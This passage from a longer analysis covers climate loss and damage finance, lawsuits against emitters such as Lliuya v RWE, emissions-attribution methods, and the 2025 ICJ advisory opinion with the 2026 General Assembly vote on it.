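The requests understate the need because each had to stay below $20 million. Climate Funds Update cites research that puts developing countries' needs at about $400 billion a year already, and between $447 billion and $894 billion a year by 2030. At $400 billion a year, everything pledged since 2023 would cover about eighteen hours. Such estimates depend on what counts as loss and damage.

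Countries had received nothing at all mainly because of a failure of procedure. The fund held $474 million in July and had four finished requests worth $77.4 million. Another billion dollars would not have given the secretariat more finished requests then, or settled the disagreement with the World Bank.

The shortage of money nevertheless slowed the procedure. The board could finance only about one in eight requests, so approving Jamaica's or Haiti's first would have left less for the other 172 applicants. Members therefore spent the meeting negotiating how to choose.

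It is less clear how much of the missing money is due to contributions being voluntary. A compulsory formula, like the one the island states proposed in 1991, would at least have prevented governments from announcing sums and then not signing for them. But governments would have had to agree on the total first. While the fund was being designed, developed countries refused even a non-binding aim of $100 billion a year, and the climate finance goal that governments set in 2024 has no target for loss and damage. Developed countries might have accepted compulsory payments only if the sums were very low. Their unwillingness to pay probably explains both why contributions are voluntary and why the pledges are small.

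*Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) reports that developed countries mobilised $136.7 billion of climate finance for developing countries in 2024. All pledges to the fund since 2023 equal about 0.6% of that amount, so a lack of public money alone does not explain why they are so small. Budgets have tightened since 2024, and aid from the main donor countries fell by 23% in 2025.

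If the board begins to approve requests quickly, the fund will soon run out of money. The board's co-chairs have warned that the fund's capital could run out by the end of 2027, and the first formal round of new contributions will start in 2027 at the earliest.

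## Attribution science and lawsuits against emitters, 2015 to 2026

While governments negotiated over the fund, some victims of climate damage sued companies in the countries where those companies are headquartered. The Paris exclusion clause does not prevent this, because a farmer suing a power company relies on national property or negligence law, not on Article 8. A company is also easier to sue than a foreign government, because national courts generally refuse to try foreign governments and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice.

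These suits are a small part of climate litigation. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law had counted 3,099 climate cases worldwide by mid-2025, according to The Asian Pacific Post's *Asia Takes Climate Battle to Court* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were in the United States, while Asia accounted for 6% of the rest and Africa for 2%. Most cases target governments, and only a few companies face claims for climate disasters, according to Dawn's *Pakistani farmers in long fight to make German firms pay* (2026).

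### A Peruvian farmer against RWE

In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in Essen, where it has its headquarters. He owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below Palcacocha, a glacial lake that has flooded the area before. According to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), he argued that carbon dioxide from RWE's power plants had helped to melt the glacier and so made a flood more likely.

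He asked the court to declare that RWE must pay part of the cost of protecting his property from a future flood, in proportion to the company's share of global emissions, according to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025). Because the flood had not happened, he did not seek compensation for past damage. He originally put RWE's share at about 0.47%, but the law firm Ashurst gives his figure as 0.38% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide.

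RWE's payment = cost of protection × RWE's share of emissions

If the works at the lake cost $4 million (a figure chosen for illustration), RWE would owe $18,800 at 0.47%, or $15,200 at 0.38%. To recover the whole cost this way, Lliuya would have to win similar cases against every other emitter. RWE could easily have afforded the sum, but the same percentage might then apply to every other property that climate change threatens.

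The Essen court dismissed the claim in 2016, and Lliuya appealed to the higher regional court in Hamm. That court visited Peru in May 2022, heard experts over two days in March 2025, and dismissed the appeal on 28 May 2025.

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets property owners act against anyone whose conduct is about to interfere with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that whoever is responsible must pay to remove the danger, regardless of fault. The judges accepted that a large emitter could owe such costs to a property owner in another country. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), they considered Lliuya's claim legally coherent if his facts were true. They rejected it on the evidence because the risk to his house was too low.

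Both sides claimed success. Germanwatch, which supported Lliuya, said in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the court had made legal history. RWE (2025) said an attempt to create a precedent had failed, and warned that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

Germanwatch has a good point about the court's reasoning, but that reasoning carries less weight than a judgment for Lliuya would have. The court could have dismissed the claim without accepting that emitters can be liable, and other courts are free to disagree. The court also did not have to decide how much of the danger came from RWE. The judges refused leave to appeal further, though CMS notes that Lliuya could challenge that refusal at the Federal Court of Justice.

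Of the four grounds for payment, this is closest to strict liability, though Lliuya still had to prove a sufficient danger.

### From emissions to a hazard

Under Lliuya's formula, a company with 0.38% of emissions is responsible for 0.38% of the danger. Some of the danger would exist without climate change, so scientists first estimate how much of it warming has caused. Dividing that part among companies according to their emissions is a reasonable starting point for carbon dioxide, which mixes throughout the atmosphere and warms the planet equally whoever emits it. A court would have no comparable way to divide harm from AI systems among their developers.

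An early method works with probabilities. If warming has tripled the chance of a flood, then two-thirds of the present risk is due to warming:

1 − (risk without warming ÷ risk with warming) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

A company with 0.38% of emissions would then be responsible for 0.38% of two-thirds, or about 0.25% of the harm.

Other claimants multiply a company's share of emissions by the percentage by which climate change intensified the event. In October 2026 Brazilian prosecutors sued Shell's local subsidiary for $108 million over the 2024 floods, according to The Straits Times' *Brazil prosecutors sue Shell for US$108 million over deadly 2024 floods* (2026). The case is domestic, but foreign claimants could use the same method. According to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pourquoi Shell est sommé de payer la facture de catastrophes climatiques* (2026), it relies on a study which found that climate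 change made the rain 12% heavier, and on an estimate that Shell accounts for 2.02% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Multiplying the two gives 0.24%, or $2.4 million for every billion dollars of damage.

The weakness of such calculations is that damage does not rise in proportion to rainfall. If a flood wall can hold back all but the last few centimetres of water, those centimetres may cause nearly all the damage.

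### How Callahan and Mankin traced losses to companies

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (*Nature*, 2025), Callahan and Mankin tried to trace the whole chain from a company's emissions to lost income. For each of 111 large fossil fuel producers, they asked how much richer the world would be if that producer's emissions had not warmed it.

1. **Emissions.** They took each company's emissions from a public database based largely on production records. It includes both what the company emits while producing fuel and what its customers emit by burning it. Chevron's total from 1920 to 2020 was 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon.
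2. **Global warming.** They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, then again without the company's. The difference is the company's contribution. For Chevron it was about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.
3. **Local heat.** Using patterns from 80 simulations by more detailed models, they converted global warming into changes in the five hottest days of the year in each region. ExxonMobil had made those days 0.036°C hotter on average over 1991–2020.
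4. **Money.** They applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each degree added to their five hottest days. Temperate regions are much less affected. Callahan and Mankin assumed that an economy recovers from a hot year within two or three years.

In a simplified example, a company has made the hottest days 0.036°C hotter in a tropical region with a $100 billion economy. If each degree lowers growth by one percentage point, growth falls by 0.036 points and the region loses about $36 million that year. Callahan and Mankin added up losses like this across the world over thirty years, repeating the calculation 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty at each step.

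| Emitter | Average estimate of losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 111 companies | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |

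The ranges are wide, but even the lowest figure for Chevron is nearly a thousand times what governments have pledged to the climate fund. The losses fell mostly on the tropics. Heat from the top five companies reduced annual income per person by more than 1% across South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, while the United States and Europe lost less.

The estimates are much less certain for single events, which victims usually sue over. Chevron's emissions cost France about $3 billion in the 2003 heatwave, with a range of $50 million to $7 billion. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, the average estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range extends to a gain of about $1 billion.

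The bill also depends on when one starts counting. For a company with 5% of global emissions, Callahan and Mankin calculate:

| Count emissions from | Reason for the date | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1850 | Start of the emissions record | $4.2 trillion |
| 1977 | ExxonMobil's first reported accurate projection of warming | $3.3 trillion |
| 1990 | About when scientists reached a consensus | $2.5 trillion |

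The choice among these dates is legal rather than scientific. A court applying strict liability might count all of a company's emissions, while one that required negligence would probably start counting when the company knew of the danger.

### How far the method helps a claimant

Callahan and Mankin's calculation covers extreme heat, and according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, people who lost property to flooding and wind in Hurricane Helene could not easily use it. The foreign claimants in Germany, Switzerland and England are suing over a glacial lake, a rising sea, a typhoon and heavy rain. Callahan and Mankin's claim that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed" is therefore too strong for these lawsuits. They expect others to extend the framework to such hazards, but each hazard would need its own estimate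 of how warming changes it and what damage follows.

Many courts ask whether the claimant would have suffered the injury "but for" the defendant's conduct, a test that is easier to meet for a region's income than for a person's house. (The International Court of Justice has its own test for claims between states.) Without Chevron's emissions, a region's income would have been slightly higher, so Chevron caused part of the loss under this test. But a storm generally either destroys a house or doesn't, and if the wind would have destroyed it even without Chevron's contribution, the owner fails the test. Dividing the damage among emitters by their share of emissions avoids this problem, but Callahan and Mankin note that courts may be reluctant to accept that method.

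An oil company could also object that its customers burned the fuel, and that other producers would have sold them more if it had sold less. The model does not account for this, because it removes the company's emissions and holds the rest of the oil trade constant. It measures the damage those emissions did, which may be more than the damage the world would have avoided if the company had never existed. Courts would also have to avoid charging twice for the same tonne of emissions, which would happen if one court charged a gas producer for its customers' emissions and another charged a power company for burning the same gas.

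Finally, the $28 trillion is a gross figure, because Callahan and Mankin do not subtract the great prosperity that fossil fuels also produced. They reply that a drug maker that hides side effects cannot excuse itself by pointing to the drug's benefits, and that the people who suffer most from the heat benefited least from the fuel. This reply is persuasive about harm to a Pakistani farmer who used very little oil, but it is weaker as an argument for charging producers the entire global sum, since some of the losses fell on people who gained a good deal from cheap energy.

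### Three suits still pending in late 2026

| Claimants | Company and court | What they want | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four residents of Pari, Indonesia | Holcim, in Zug, Switzerland | Emission cuts and compensation for present and future damage | The court admitted the case in December 2025, and Holcim announced an appeal |
| 103 survivors of Typhoon Rai, Philippines | Shell, in London | Compensation and an order restricting harmful activities | Filed in December 2025 |
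| 39 farmers from Sindh, Pakistan | RWE and Heidelberg Materials, in Heidelberg, Germany | Compensation for losses in the 2022 floods | Pending in November 2026 |

Pari covers only 42 hectares. Environmentalists say 11% of the island has already disappeared and the sea could cover the rest by 2050, according to The Star's *Swiss court to hear landmark climate case against cement giant* (2025). The islanders are suing Holcim, a cement maker, under Swiss rules that protect personal rights and require compensation for unlawful harm. So far the court has only agreed to hear their claim. It will consider whether Holcim owes them anything only if that decision survives the appeal, as Schellenberg Wittmer's *Climate case Asmania et al. v. Holcim* (2025) explains. The islanders have also obtained legal aid, which required a judge to find that their claim did not appear hopeless, according to the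 Climate Litigation Database's *Asmania et al. vs Holcim*.

Typhoon Rai, known in the Philippines as Odette, killed about 400 people in December 2021 and caused nearly $1 billion in damage. One of the claimants in a case against Shell over the typhoon is Arnold Obguia, a fisherman who survived by clinging to a broken sea wall. John (2026) reports in *Big Oil, Climate Change, and a ‘Smoking Gun’* that Obguia then rebuilt his house from the debris. The case began with 67 claimants and had grown to 103 when their lawyers filed it, according to *Filipino Super Typhoon Odette survivors file landmark climate damages case against Shell*, published by Greenpeace, one of the groups behind the case.

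The claimants' campaign document, *Casquejo and others v Shell plc and another*, says that warming has roughly doubled the likelihood of such a disaster. The probability method therefore attributes half the harm to warming, and Shell's 2.02% share of that half is about 1% of all the harm. That would be roughly $10 million for the whole typhoon, and the claimants suffered only a small part of the total losses.

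They also accuse Shell of negligence, saying it had known since at least 1965 that fossil fuels were warming the planet and later funded climate denial. Proving negligence would help them show fault, but they would still have to show how much of their loss Shell caused. Shell calls the case "baseless" and denies having had unique knowledge of climate change, according to Kennedys' *Climate justice and corporate liability*. The English court is to apply Philippine law because the harm happened in the Philippines.

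The Pakistani case builds most directly on Lliuya's. Roda Verheyen, a German lawyer involved in both, and Mace had argued in 2016 that the Paris texts did not rule out claims under other law. The farmers have already lost crops, animals and homes, so a court cannot dismiss their claim for the same reason as Lliuya's. Verheyen also accuses the companies of acting wrongfully, saying they knew of the danger from the 1960s and did too little to cut emissions. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

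The farmers estimate RWE's share of global industrial emissions at 0.68%, nearly twice the 0.38% in Lliuya's case, and Heidelberg's at 0.12%. The sum therefore depends heavily on which emissions estimate is used. Applied to the full $30 billion of flood damage in Pakistan, the farmers' percentages give $204 million for RWE and $36 million for Heidelberg. These figures are upper limits, since warming did not cause all the damage and the case covers only 39 people's losses. Even so, the $240 million total for two companies and one disaster is more than a quarter of what governments have pledged to the fund.

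### Payments so far and the effect on the talks

No foreign victim has yet received compensation through these suits. By May 2025, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded and none had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). In November 2026, lawyers still described a court order making an emitter pay in proportion to its emissions as a future breakthrough, Dawn reported. Lliuya's case took almost ten years and ended without a payment.

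There is also no good evidence that the suits changed what governments offered in the climate talks. Governments agreed to create the fund more than two years before the Hamm ruling, and the bargaining at COP27 explains that agreement well enough. New pledges fell in 2025, the year of the ruling, and in Antalya developed countries still resisted stronger wording on contributions. Shrinking aid budgets probably explain part of this, so neither fact rules out that the ruling had some effect.

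This is not very surprising, because different people would pay. If RWE lost, its shareholders would bear the cost rather than the German treasury, and a larger German contribution to the fund would not stop the Pakistani farmers from suing. A government might offer more if victims gave up their claims against its companies, as Canada gave up its claim over the Soviet satellite, but the climate texts contain no such exchange. If a company is ordered to pay, it will have a reason to ask its government to seek such an exchange.

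## The International Court of Justice opinion and the General Assembly vote, 2025 to 2026

A vulnerable country that wants compensation from another state, rather than from a company, has to rely on international law. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice rejected large emitters' argument that the climate treaties, which provide no compensation, had replaced the general law of state responsibility.

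### The two questions and the status of the answer

Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) traces the case to a group of Pacific law students who began lobbying their governments in 2019. Vanuatu took up their idea, and on 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly put two questions to the Court without any state objecting. The text of the opinion, published as the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), gives them in full. Shortened, they are:

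- What obligations do states have under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for other states and for present and future generations?
- What are the legal consequences under these obligations for states that, by their acts and omissions, "have caused significant harm" to the climate system, with respect to vulnerable states and to affected peoples and individuals?

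Advisory opinions are not binding. States that bring a dispute to the Court consent to obey its judgment, but no state gives that consent in advisory proceedings, so a government can in principle reject the Court's conclusions. But the Court was describing law that it considered already binding, so a government that ignores the opinion may still be breaching the treaty or customary duty the Court described. A judge who later hears a claim against that government will probably start from the Court's description.

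The Court did not name any state as responsible. It said in paragraph 406 that responsibility can be established only case by case, and that its task was to set out the general framework.

All fifteen judges voted for every numbered conclusion, which happens in fewer than one in five advisory opinions. The conclusion on the second question is that a state which breaches its climate obligations is responsible for the breach and may owe full reparation if the claimant shows a sufficient causal link. The judges did not vote separately on the reasoning, which contains the Court's treatment of the Paris exclusion clause and most of its detail on causation. Eleven of them appended separate opinions or declarations, individually or jointly, so the unanimous vote does not show that they agreed on every step of the reasoning.

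### Harm that breaks no rule

In paragraph 405, the Court read the second question as concerning only the consequences of internationally wrongful acts, although the words "caused significant harm" could cover every state whose emissions did damage, whether or not it had broken the law. The Court declined to address the rules on injuries from acts that international law does not prohibit, which it said fell outside the question.

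The opinion's most important limit as a precedent is that the Court dealt only with the breach of an obligation, one of the four grounds on which a country might pay for harm abroad. It neither endorsed nor rejected the International Law Commission's 2006 scheme of strict liability.

Suppose a country always regulated its power stations as strictly as the law required at the time, but their emissions still helped raise the sea around an atoll. The opinion would neither support a claim by the atoll's government for that damage nor prove that the emitting country owes nothing. The same would be true of any other industry that injures foreigners despite proper supervision by its home government.

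### Whether the climate treaties had replaced the general law

Governments had made two separate arguments. The first was that the climate treaties contain all of a state's obligations on climate change, so no wider duty to prevent harm applies. The Court rejected this in its answer to the first question. The second was that, whatever the obligations are, the treaties alone determine what happens when a state breaches them. In paragraph 410 the Court observed that rejecting the first argument did not settle the second.

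Both arguments rely on *lex specialis*, the principle that a special rule displaces a general one. Under paragraph 411, either the two rules must actually be inconsistent or there must be a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. Under paragraph 412, that intention has to appear in the climate treaties themselves, and the special rules determine how far the exclusion extends. The emitters therefore had to show that governments had agreed to remove the ordinary consequences of a breach, not just that the treaties had some procedures of their own.

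According to paragraph 413, participants pointed to three such procedures.

| Procedure | What the Court found |
| --- | --- |
| Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, on loss and damage | It encourages cooperation and does not address liability or compensation (414 and 415) |
| Article 15, which sets up a committee on compliance | The committee is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot settle disputes or provide remedies (416) |
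| Article 14 of the UNFCCC, on settling disputes, which the Paris Agreement adopts | It names no special rules for judges or arbitrators to apply, so they should apply the general ones (417) |

The Court concluded that governments had not intended to exclude the general rules (para. 418). It found support in several states' declarations on joining the treaties and in most of the participants' replies to a judge's question (para. 419). The Court treated the declarations as evidence of what the treaties mean, and did not need Nauru's argument from customary law. The general law of state responsibility therefore applies to breaches of the climate treaties and to loss and damage (para. 420).

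### How the exclusion clause helped claimants

The governments that asked for the Paris exclusion clause wanted protection from claims, but the Court cited it in paragraph 415 to confirm that Article 8 does not deal with liability. The Court had already drawn that conclusion from the words "on a cooperative and facilitative basis". It also cited the climate fund's governing instrument, which describes the fund's support as "complementary and additional", as confirmation that governments had not based their contributions on state responsibility.

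If Article 8 and the fund have nothing to do with liability, they cannot be a special system of liability that displaces the ordinary one. Under a workers' compensation scheme, an injured worker can receive a fixed payment without proving fault and, in exchange, lose the right to sue. The scheme can replace a lawsuit because it openly compensates the worker for the injury. An employer who insists that the money is a gift, unconnected with the accident, will find it hard to argue later that it settled the worker's claim.

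Developed countries were in a similar position to that employer. For decades they had maintained that money for loss and damage was not compensation, and they had obtained wording to that effect. They could not easily present the same arrangements as the agreed, exclusive system for compensating climate damage. To displace the general law, they would have needed a provision stating, for example, that states may seek redress for climate damage only through the Warsaw mechanism. Vulnerable countries would presumably have wanted a great deal of money to agree to that.

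The Court relied first on the text of Article 8 and would very likely have reached the same result without the clause. But the clause didn't help the emitters, and it gave the other side an extra argument. The Court also didn't need the deleted phrase protecting existing rights. Its conclusion is close to the one Mace and Verheyen defended in 2016, that the clause limits only Article 8.

None of this obliges anyone to discuss compensation at a COP, and the clause can still help keep the subject out of the talks there.

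### What counts as a breach

A state acts wrongfully if it breaks an obligation to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court said that emitting these gases is not in itself wrongful (427 and 429). Some of the obligations, such as the duty to prepare a national plan for cutting emissions, come from treaties. The most important one in customary law is the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, which applies to every state, including those outside the climate treaties.

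The standard for this duty is due diligence, so a state is responsible only if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent the harm (409). The Court called this standard stringent, but how much a state must do depends on its capabilities, the science available to it and relevant international rules, so Chad would not have to do as much as Canada.

According to the Court, a state that complies with the climate treaties has probably also done most of what customary law requires. A state outside the treaties can meet its customary duty by cooperating in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies conform. Withdrawing from the climate treaties therefore ends the United States' treaty obligations but not its customary duty, and leaves it without the easiest evidence of compliance.

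Companies emit much of the carbon dioxide, and some participants argued that states cannot answer for what private companies do. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that the conduct at issue is the state's own failure in its duty to regulate those companies. A state may be responsible, for example, if it did not pass the laws needed to limit emissions from firms under its jurisdiction. Under paragraph 427, a state's failure to act appropriately on fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies may also be wrongful. Claimants therefore need to show what a diligent government would have required of an oil company.

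In paragraph 423 of the opinion, the Court distinguished the date an obligation began from the date a state breached it, and left both to be decided in future cases. A great deal of money depends on these dates, as it does in Callahan and Mankin's estimates for companies.

### Many emitters and many victims

Paragraph 425 separates two meanings of "attribution" that participants had mixed up. Scientific attribution estimates how much different causes contributed to an event, while legal attribution treats an act or omission as that of a particular state. A ministry's failure to regulate power stations is legally attributable to its state even if no one can say how many floods resulted.

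Some states had argued that no one can apply the law of responsibility when nearly two hundred countries have emitted for different lengths of time and all suffered some of the damage. The Court accepted that this makes it harder to determine what one state's breach caused, but not that it makes it impossible. Science can establish each state's total contribution to emissions, both historical and current (429). In a case about the war in the Congo, the Court had said that judges should sometimes divide responsibility for an injury among several actors, and it considered that this principle applied generally (430).

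An injured state may therefore make a claim against one responsible state without suing the rest (431). This helps a small country that could not afford to sue forty governments. But this right does not mean that the one defendant must pay for everyone's emissions.

A state that has suffered no damage may also bring a claim, because the Court classed the main climate obligations as *erga omnes*, or owed to the international community as a whole. If Ireland believed that a large emitter was in breach, it could demand an end to the breach and ask for reparation on behalf of Tuvalu, but it could not ask for money for itself (443).

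### The causal link

To obtain reparation, a claimant must prove both damage and a causal link to the breach (433). The Court kept its usual standard for that link, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and said that this was flexible enough for climate cases (436). It was not convinced by participants who said that nobody could ever prove such a link for climate change, or by others who wanted the Court to presume it (435).

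The Court divided causation into two parts (paragraph 437). A claimant must show, often with scientific evidence, that an event or trend is due to human-made climate change. It must also show how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which judges must decide on the facts of each claim. The Court acknowledged that the causal link is "more tenuous" than for local sources of pollution, but said that it is not impossible to identify (paragraph 438).

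In the second part, the Court wrote of attributing damage to a state, but its general standard requires a link between the damage and the state's wrongful act. The two approaches can produce very different results, and the Court did not work through the difference. A state may have produced 5% of the world's emissions, most of them before it had any duty to limit them or at levels that due diligence allowed. Figures on its total emissions, which the Court mentioned approvingly, do not show how much extra warming its breach caused. That would require an estimate of what the state would have emitted if it had met its obligations.

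### What a responsible state would owe

A state that breaches an obligation must still perform it. If the breach is continuing, the state must end it, which may mean revoking laws and administrative measures and using all available means to cut emissions as far as its obligations require (447 and 448). A claimant can seek both performance and an end to the breach without proving damage.

If it does prove damage and causation, it is entitled to full reparation. The United Nations text explains how its three forms might apply to climate damage:

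- **Restitution** is often impossible for environmental harm, as the Court recognised, but it might include rebuilding infrastructure and restoring ecosystems (451).
- **Compensation** can cover damage to the environment itself, the loss of what an ecosystem provided before it recovered, and the injured state's expenses (453).
- **Satisfaction** might be an apology, an expression of regret, a public acknowledgement or education about climate change (455). A court's formal declaration that a state acted wrongfully may also count.

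Climate damage is hard to measure, so paragraph 454 on the "global sum" could be useful. When the evidence leaves the exact extent of the damage uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a single overall amount within the range the evidence indicates, taking fairness into account. The Court had done this for Congo's losses in the war with Uganda.

A global sum would help a government that knows a reef is dead but can't say whether it was worth $30 million or $90 million. But the paragraph on global sums concerns uncertainty about the extent of the damage, so the government would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage.

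### The harbour claim, step by step

The island state from the earlier example, which lost its only harbour to a cyclone in 2018, needs $200 million to rebuild it. It sues a large industrial emitter for failing to regulate its power stations. The facts and figures are invented, but the requirements come from the opinion and the general law.

| Step | What the island must show | Where the claim could fail |
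| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction | The emitter has consented to have this court or tribunal decide the case | It has not, and the opinion creates no new forum |
| Obligation | The duty already existed when the emitter neglected its power stations | The neglect came too early |
| Breach | The government did not take measures within its power | It did take them, or its treaty compliance persuades the judges that it did enough |
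| Legal attribution | The failure to regulate was the government's own | This should seldom be a problem after paragraph 428 |
| Climate change and the cyclone | Warming made the cyclone or its damage worse | The science on this particular storm is too uncertain |
| The breach and the harbour | The emitter's neglect had a sufficiently direct and certain link to the loss | The judges find its contribution too remote, or cannot separate it from lawful emissions |
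| Amount | The cost of the damage, or evidence of a range | Poor records lead to a low award |

Suppose that the island succeeds at every step. Experts persuade the judges that warming accounts for 40% of the damage, that the emitter contributed 5% of the warming, and that a fifth of its contribution resulted from its failure to regulate. If the judges simply multiply these figures, the award is:

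$200 million × 40% × 5% × 20% = $800,000

That is 0.4% of the cost of the harbour. The Court did not prescribe this method, and judges might prefer a more generous one. The last factor shows why a claim against a state can be worth less than one against a company. Lliuya did not have to prove that RWE was at fault, so he could base his demand on all of the company's emissions. The island can claim only for the emissions that the emitter's breach added. Without the last factor, it would receive $4 million.

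The claim seems most likely to fail on jurisdiction or on the link between the breach and the damage to the harbour. Large emitters have little reason to consent to such a case, and the island cannot force them to. If the claim fails only on causation, the judges could still declare that the emitter broke the law and order it to stop. Argentina received such a declaration, but no compensation, in its dispute with Uruguay over pulp mills.

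If an island state cannot prove that an emitter breached an obligation, it gets no compensation, even if scientists have calculated the emitter's share of the damage to the dollar. Under a strict liability scheme, it would not have to prove an obligation or a breach, but no treaty establishes such a scheme for climate damage.

### The abandoned register

Vanuatu next wanted the General Assembly to put the opinion into practice. Its draft resolution, circulated in early 2026, called for an "International Register of Damage" that would have recorded climate loss and damage. According to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*, states could have used it to record both evidence and claims.

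A register doesn't compensate anyone, but it would have helped with some of the steps above. The island could have filed engineers' reports and repair bills in a standard form in 2018, instead of assembling them for a lawsuit ten years later. The register would also have provided a running total of the damage, which would probably have led to demands that somebody pay it.

The United States tried to stop the whole resolution. Islands Business' *Vanuatu-US in climate resolution standoff* reports that the State Department sent a cable to all American embassies saying it "strongly objects". According to iNFOnews, the United States wanted other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text, which the cable called "even more problematic" than the Court's opinion. Candy Ofime, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, expected resistance from rich, high-emitting countries worried about financial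 liability.

Vanuatu kept the resolution but by April had set the register aside after a backlash, Terra Daily reported. It also replaced a call for a "rapid, just and quantified" phase-out of fossil fuels with the milder phrase "transition away". Its climate justice envoy, Lee-Ann Sackett, called that change a "major concession", according to the climate news site Drilled.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), provides for a report by the UN Secretary-General in 2027 on ways to advance compliance with the obligations that the Court identified, and for further discussion in the Assembly's 2028 session. The report must not imply "any determination of responsibility" or alter states' legal positions. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) objects that a report on compliance cannot identify who has failed to comply under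 these conditions. The report is also unlikely to contain much new evidence, since the Secretary-General has to write it within existing resources.

In paragraph 9 of the resolution, the Assembly called on states to comply with their obligations. It also noted the Court's finding that a breach may lead to full reparation if the claimant shows the causal link, but it did not apply the Court's conditions to anyone. Some press accounts made the resolution sound stronger than it is. Arab News, for example, wrote that it urged states in violation to provide full reparation.

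### The vote of 20 May 2026

The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions and 16 states not voting. Before the vote, a group of mainly oil-producing states proposed four amendments, and the Assembly rejected them all. The counts are in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
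| Delete the 2028 agenda item | 33 | 100 | 23 |
| Refer to the Court's views "as appropriate" instead of to obligations it had identified | 34 | 97 | 26 |
| Add wording on climate finance and change the paragraph on energy (one vote on both) | 53 | 91 | 20 |
| The whole resolution, unamended | 141 | 8 | 28 |

The eight opponents were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The American delegate said the Assembly was treating a non-binding opinion as if it created obligations. She also argued that the Court had got the law wrong, because states' climate obligations come only from the climate treaties and there is no general duty to prevent harm to the global climate. Saudi Arabia likewise wanted to confine obligations to the treaties. Russia denied that states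 owe climate obligations to the international community as a whole.

Israel's delegate spoke most directly about money, warning at a later sitting that the wording on reparation might imply "broad tortious liability" and invite new claims in international tribunals and domestic courts (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026).

The opinion is not binding, but the Court was describing obligations that it thought states already had. The dispute over customary law is a more serious problem, because if enough states reject a duty to protect the climate, a later court might hesitate to enforce it.

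The 141 votes overstate the agreement on that question. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that, of the twenty governments that offered money for loss and damage in Dubai in 2023, nineteen voted for the resolution and the other, the United States, voted against it. But several of the nineteen attached reservations. The United Kingdom still doubted that customary law applies to protecting the climate, and Canada thought that such law was not yet fully developed. Australia said that its vote did not mean it agreed with every part of the opinion. The EU, Norway and Switzerland stressed that the resolution or the Secretary-General's report should not determine who is responsible.

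A claimant would therefore have a stronger case against Britain or Canada if it relied on the Paris Agreement, whose obligations both countries accept. Once the United States has left the UNFCCC, a claim against it would depend mainly on the customary duty that the US government denies.

Countries abstained for different reasons. India worried that the Assembly was giving the opinion a nearly binding status. Like Pakistan, Nigeria and Namibia, it also complained that the text did not restate developed countries' duty to provide finance. Pakistan had led the developing countries that won the climate fund in 2022, so it is very unlikely to have abstained out of sympathy with the paying countries. AOSIS opposed the amendment on finance. It said it shared many of the aims behind the amendments but feared reopening the compromise, and that the finance amendment left out protections for small islands.

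Larger developing countries also saw themselves as possible defendants. Brazil voted in favour, but said that the paragraph on reparation must not be used to justify claims against developing countries without regard to differences in responsibility. Indonesia, another supporter, said that no one should read it as implying automatic liability or compensation. The G77 had stayed united in asking for a fund to which its members would not have to contribute. It was harder to stay united on a general rule that any state in breach must pay, because that rule could also apply to some of its members.

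Governments soon used the opinion for different purposes. In the debate, Egypt cited it to argue that climate finance is a legal obligation. AOSIS used the Court's finding on *lex specialis* to argue that accountability does not depend on the climate treaties alone. Timor-Leste quoted the opinion's strict requirements for proving causation and defended its right to keep developing its natural resources.

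The vote had no visible effect on the climate fund. Six months later in Antalya, the EU, Canada and other governments that had supported the resolution resisted stronger wording on contributions. This was consistent with their support for the resolution, because the only conclusion the Court had drawn from the fund was that it was not compensation.

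## Whether payment without liability does justice to the victims

If the climate fund gave the island state the full $200 million for its harbour, the island could rebuild. Philosophers disagree about whether the countries that warmed the climate would then still owe it anything. The answer also affects how to judge a payment that falls far short, because the island has more to complain about if the emitters are withholding money they owe than if they are only being generous.

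### Repair by those who caused the harm

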